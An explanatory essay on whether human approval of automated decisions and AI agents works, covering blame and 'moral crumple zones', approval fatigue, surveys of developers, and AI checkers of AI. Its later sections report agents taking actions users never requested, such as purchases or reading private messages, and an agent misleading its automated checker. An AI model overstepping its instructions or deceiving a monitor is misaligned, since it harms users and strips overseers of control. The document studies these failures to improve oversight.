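On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons within two years but did not agree on whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

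### Does an approver make someone answerable?

Some people defend human approval even where reviewers catch few errors, because it makes an identifiable person answerable for each decision. Sánchez writes that a licensed clinician is responsible for an unaided diagnosis, while responsibility for a diagnosis made with AI is spread across developers, hospitals and users. Requiring a signature seems to return that responsibility to one person.

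But a signature makes it fair to blame the reviewer only if three things are true:

1. She could have known that the output was wrong.
2. She could have refused to approve it.
3. She had both a reason to look and the time to do so.

| Case | Could she have known? | Could she have refused? | Reason and time to look? | Who has answered for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Perhaps, by opening the file | Yes, formally | Very little time, on the disputed figures | The company is defending two lawsuits |
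| Polish job centres | Sometimes, from the interview | Yes | Little time, and fear of supervisors | The state, which abolished the system |
| Robodebt | Usually no reviewer | – | – | The government and some senior officials |
| X-ray reports | Yes, from the image | Yes | Yes | The radiologist who signs |
| Minab | Not from the outdated record alone | Apparently | Unknown | Nobody in public |

The X-ray reports are the only case where all three premises clearly hold. Even there, the radiologist can answer for what she could see in the image, but not for a slow decline in the model's accuracy that would show up only across thousands of patients. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using when outside researchers found that it was only modestly better than chance at telling sick patients from others.

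When the premises are false, the reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone, M. C. Elish's term for a person who takes the blame in place of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes, and many people blamed them for the accident, but they had been working from misleading information, and punishing them would not have fixed the indicator.

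Elish's argument is about misplaced blame, so it does not excuse every reviewer. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She could have seen Herzberg and braked, and it was her job to watch the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

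Federal investigators also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for failing to supervise its drivers properly. Uber had asked one person to watch a machine for hours, a job in which attention predictably fades. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, and Vasquez, who was partly to blame, was the only person convicted.

The best reply to the argument from answerability is that the organisation can be responsible instead. It chooses the software, sets each reviewer's caseload, and controls what appears on the screen. If a caseworker has two minutes and no access to the file, her employer knows this before she makes her first mistake and, unlike her, can fix it.

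Robodebt shows that inquiries can establish responsibility even when no person approved each decision. The royal commission traced the decisions of ministers and senior officials who had designed the scheme or kept it going. A later public service investigation found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. If caseworkers had signed off each debt, thousands of junior staff would have been blamed too. The government repaid the money it had wrongly collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

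Holding a company or state responsible has its own weaknesses. A company can treat a settlement as a business expense, and taxpayers funded the Robodebt compensation. Most of the officials involved had left the public service, which limited how far it could punish them. Years passed before anyone answered for the scheme, while a reviewer with the authority to stop a false debt could have done so the same day.

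For this reason, individual responsibility is still worth having where the three premises hold. A physician who could lose her licence has a reason to resist a manager who wants her to sign faster. But the Cigna doctors were also licensed, and some appear to have signed tens of thousands of denials. A licence is therefore not enough if the employer sets the pace and few patients appeal.

The two kinds of responsibility can support each other. An organisation could be required to show that its reviewers had the time, the evidence and the freedom to refuse before it could blame a reviewer's mistake. The California judge's reasoning about Cigna partly supports this approach, since the company could not satisfy its duty just by having a doctor sign.

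A court is unlikely to apply such a test to Minab soon, because governments rarely let outsiders judge their military operations. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would place obligations on the institution even if no officer had been found guilty. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that in July lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the existing investigation. The Pentagon says humans approved the strike, but it has not publicly named them or explained what they knew.

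## Overseeing systems that produce more than people can review

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, and chooses most of those steps itself. Suppose the benefits office introduces an agent that takes 30 steps to process a housing claim. If a caseworker who handles 100 claims a day had to approve every step, they would have 3,000 steps to review and less than ten seconds for each.

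The wrong steps would also be rare, which makes them easy to miss. If 99.5 percent of steps are right and errors are independent, about 14 percent of claims contain a wrong step, but only one in 200 approval requests is for a wrong step. Checking only the finished decision would be quicker, but the agent could email the claimant's medical records to her landlord and still produce a faultless decision letter.

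Programmers already work with agents on this scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Each instruction from a user led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and some led to over 100 actions. Reading 2,400 words takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute, and a typical session had about four such rounds. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, so a user who reviews the work is mostly judging the agent's choices.

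### How oversight can wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Someone who uses an agent to get a job done must also judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and every careful check delays the job. The agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. The record of the agent's work is long and scattered across plans, commands and reasoning, so a user may be unable to find out why the agent changed course.

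People then rely on shortcuts. One is to treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but a plan to "tidy the claimant's file" does not show that the agent will delete a payslip that looks like a duplicate. Another is to assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, but a test of whether the agent calculated a payment will not catch an outdated rent limit unless somebody thought to test for one.

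Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals reward outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries, and those outputs encourage users to be more careless. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while the work is under way. That makes adapting harder, but finding out whether people manage it requires observing experienced users.

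### What users do with approval requests

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 percent. This looks more like a move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring and stepping in when needed (on the loop) than simple neglect, though the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

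Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone proves little. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. They seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, although they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found an error.

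Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice dangerous requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

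This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but it shows attention falling within a session rather than a lasting loss of ability. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. And Anthropic had a reason to publish figures that make human approval look bad, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace human approval by default.

Independent surveys also find that many people approve requests carelessly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 21 percent said they approve by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking each request "defeats the point of being faster".

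*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 percent. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems.

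### Deciding what people should look at

In the same survey, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write. Many already oversee agents at several stages of the work. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. An organisation that cannot check everything must choose what to leave unchecked, and each method misses different errors.

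| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible or high-stakes steps | A wrong payment, deletion or message, before it takes effect | Harm from steps that nobody classed as serious |
| Random sampling after the fact | Common errors, and how common they are | Rare errors, and any error in time to stop it |
| Monitoring patterns across outputs | Bias, gradual decline and sudden changes | Which particular outputs are wrong |

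Asking people to approve only serious steps fits how they say they behave. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they check requests to change or delete files, or to gain extra privileges, more carefully than other requests. But asking for approval less often does not guarantee better decisions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

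| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model clears some actions and the person decides the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, seven of the ten approval requests were for actions people had not asked for, yet people approved 46 percent of those. People in the third group could have decided in advance by setting rules to "allow" or "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about.

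Participants spent only about 11 minutes on the study, so it could not measure the main benefit of asking less often, which is less fatigue over a long day. Yan also recruited extra people only for the third group, so the groups may not be fully comparable. People also sometimes accept actions they did not request; almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

Sampling works well for common errors but not for rare ones. If the benefits office sends 10,000 letters a month and reads 200 at random, it will almost certainly find an error that affects one letter in 20, but it has only about a 10 percent chance of finding one that affects five letters in the whole batch. Sampling an agent's actions also requires a record of them, and only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

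Reading samples can be dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports on eight university tutors who each had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. Over three months, the tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose conversations made the work more stimulating. But a sample that reviewers choose is no longer random, so it cannot be used to estimate reliably how common errors are.

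Some errors show up only across many outputs, such as the pronoun bias in translation that the BBC's James Fletcher described to the Reuters Institute. Finnish, for example, uses the same word for "he" and "she", so a tool translating into English has to choose, and any single "he" may be right. Suppose each text mentions one person, half the people are women, and the tool writes "he" 55 percent of the time. In 100 texts, chance alone could shift that share by about ten points either way, which would hide the bias. In 10,000 texts, the margin is about one point. The share still doesn't show which translations are wrong, and someone has to know that it should be half.

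Gaube and colleagues combine these approaches in three layers:

- In real-time oversight, a caseworker corrects or stops a single output before it does harm.
- In systemic oversight, developers or managers study results over days or weeks and change the model, the task or the way staff work.
- In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering the developers to retrain the model.

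Systemic oversight mostly prevents future harm, and it can depend on how people review decisions in real time. If caseworkers approve every decision, their records will make it look as if the system never needed correcting.

### AI that checks AI

An automated checker can examine every action without getting tired. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a checker the default for many Claude Code users, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The checker allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length.

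Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the sessions with the checker. This comparison is weaker because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two arrangements and flagged sessions are not typical.

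A second check adds most when it catches what the first one missed. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker let 116 dangerous commands through. The human testers refused only six of these, though they would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. The commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Adding the testers' decisions to the checker's would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

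Two AI systems may share even more errors, especially if they are versions of the same model or learned from the same data. If the benefits agent and its checker both use last year's rent limit, the checker will approve every letter that contains it. A simple rule that compares each letter with the current limit would catch the error. The agent can also mislead its checker. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of its checker missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions. The checker did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

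An automated checker can therefore partly replace human review, particularly for routine steps that people would approve unread. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Organisations can test agents by planting errors, as they can with people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deleting a file and then asking an agent to summarise it, to see whether the agent reports that it cannot. But a better checker also gives people less reason to maintain their own skills, as Gan and Gan's model predicts.

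### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green objects to human oversight even where there is time for it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

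1. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies require.
2. Requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to junior staff.
3. Governments should therefore make institutions justify a system, and prove that any human oversight of it works, before they adopt it.

For the first premise, Green cites London police who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake with software that estimates a defendant's risk, often overriding its recommendations to release people. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

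"Cannot" is too strong, however. Green mentions a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Yan's participants blocked about 60 percent of unrequested actions when asked to approve or reject each action, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer than 14 percent of dangerous commands. The tasks differed in many ways, but Yan's participants made only 18 decisions and read plain descriptions of familiar things such as purchases and messages. Performance probably depends heavily on such conditions. These results support a weaker premise, that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it, which is enough for Green's conclusion.

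For the second premise, Green describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the tool if it may not change any sentence, and the court's worries remain if it may.

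Green also gives examples of officials who defend a system by pointing to the people who oversee it. After facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology. These cases show that officials use oversight as an excuse, but not that governments would have rejected the systems without it. Australia went ahead with Robodebt even though it had removed the caseworkers' usual checks. The effect Green describes is plausible, but its size is unknown.

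The first stage of his two-stage alternative is for the agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, whether an algorithm is suitable depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
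|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or entirely automated | People decide, with the algorithm only where tests show that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where tests show that it helps | People decide alone |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must show through experiments that they can oversee it, ideally testing members of the public first and then the staff who will use it. It must also keep monitoring the results after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for this stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the council must approve city departments' use of surveillance technology after a public meeting.

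The experiments are the best part of this proposal. A trial with a few dozen caseworkers and some deliberately planted errors would cost little compared with the harm from thousands of wrong refusals. The case for public approval is weaker, because Green demands evidence that human oversight works but offers none that public review stops bad systems. A council's approval might even make a flawed system look more legitimate than a caseworker's signature does.

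### The claim to a hearing

Green does not want to abolish individual review, and it is worth keeping because it can catch errors that automated checks and aggregate figures miss. Suppose the benefits office refuses a woman's claim because its records say she lives with a partner, who moved out last month. The system applied the rules correctly to the data it had, so an automated checker with the same records would approve the refusal, and one such case would not show up in the monthly figures. But the woman can tell a caseworker that her partner has moved out.

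Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or personal circumstances. But he criticises laws that let people ask for human review after an automated decision. These laws put the burden of seeking review on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to do so. Reviewers also tend to override algorithms badly.

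The first objection is serious. The second has less force here, because the usual experiments test whether people can judge an algorithm's output from the case in front of them, while a claimant can bring facts that neither the system nor the reviewer had. Accuracy is also not the only reason to hear her. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising, and a lower error rate would not remove that complaint.

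Holding hearings on request also takes far less staff time than approving every step. If 3 percent of 10,000 claimants a month ask for a half-hour hearing, the hearings take 150 hours, or roughly one full-time caseworker. But the office has to tell claimants clearly that they can ask. Otherwise, few requests may only mean that claimants did not know about the right.
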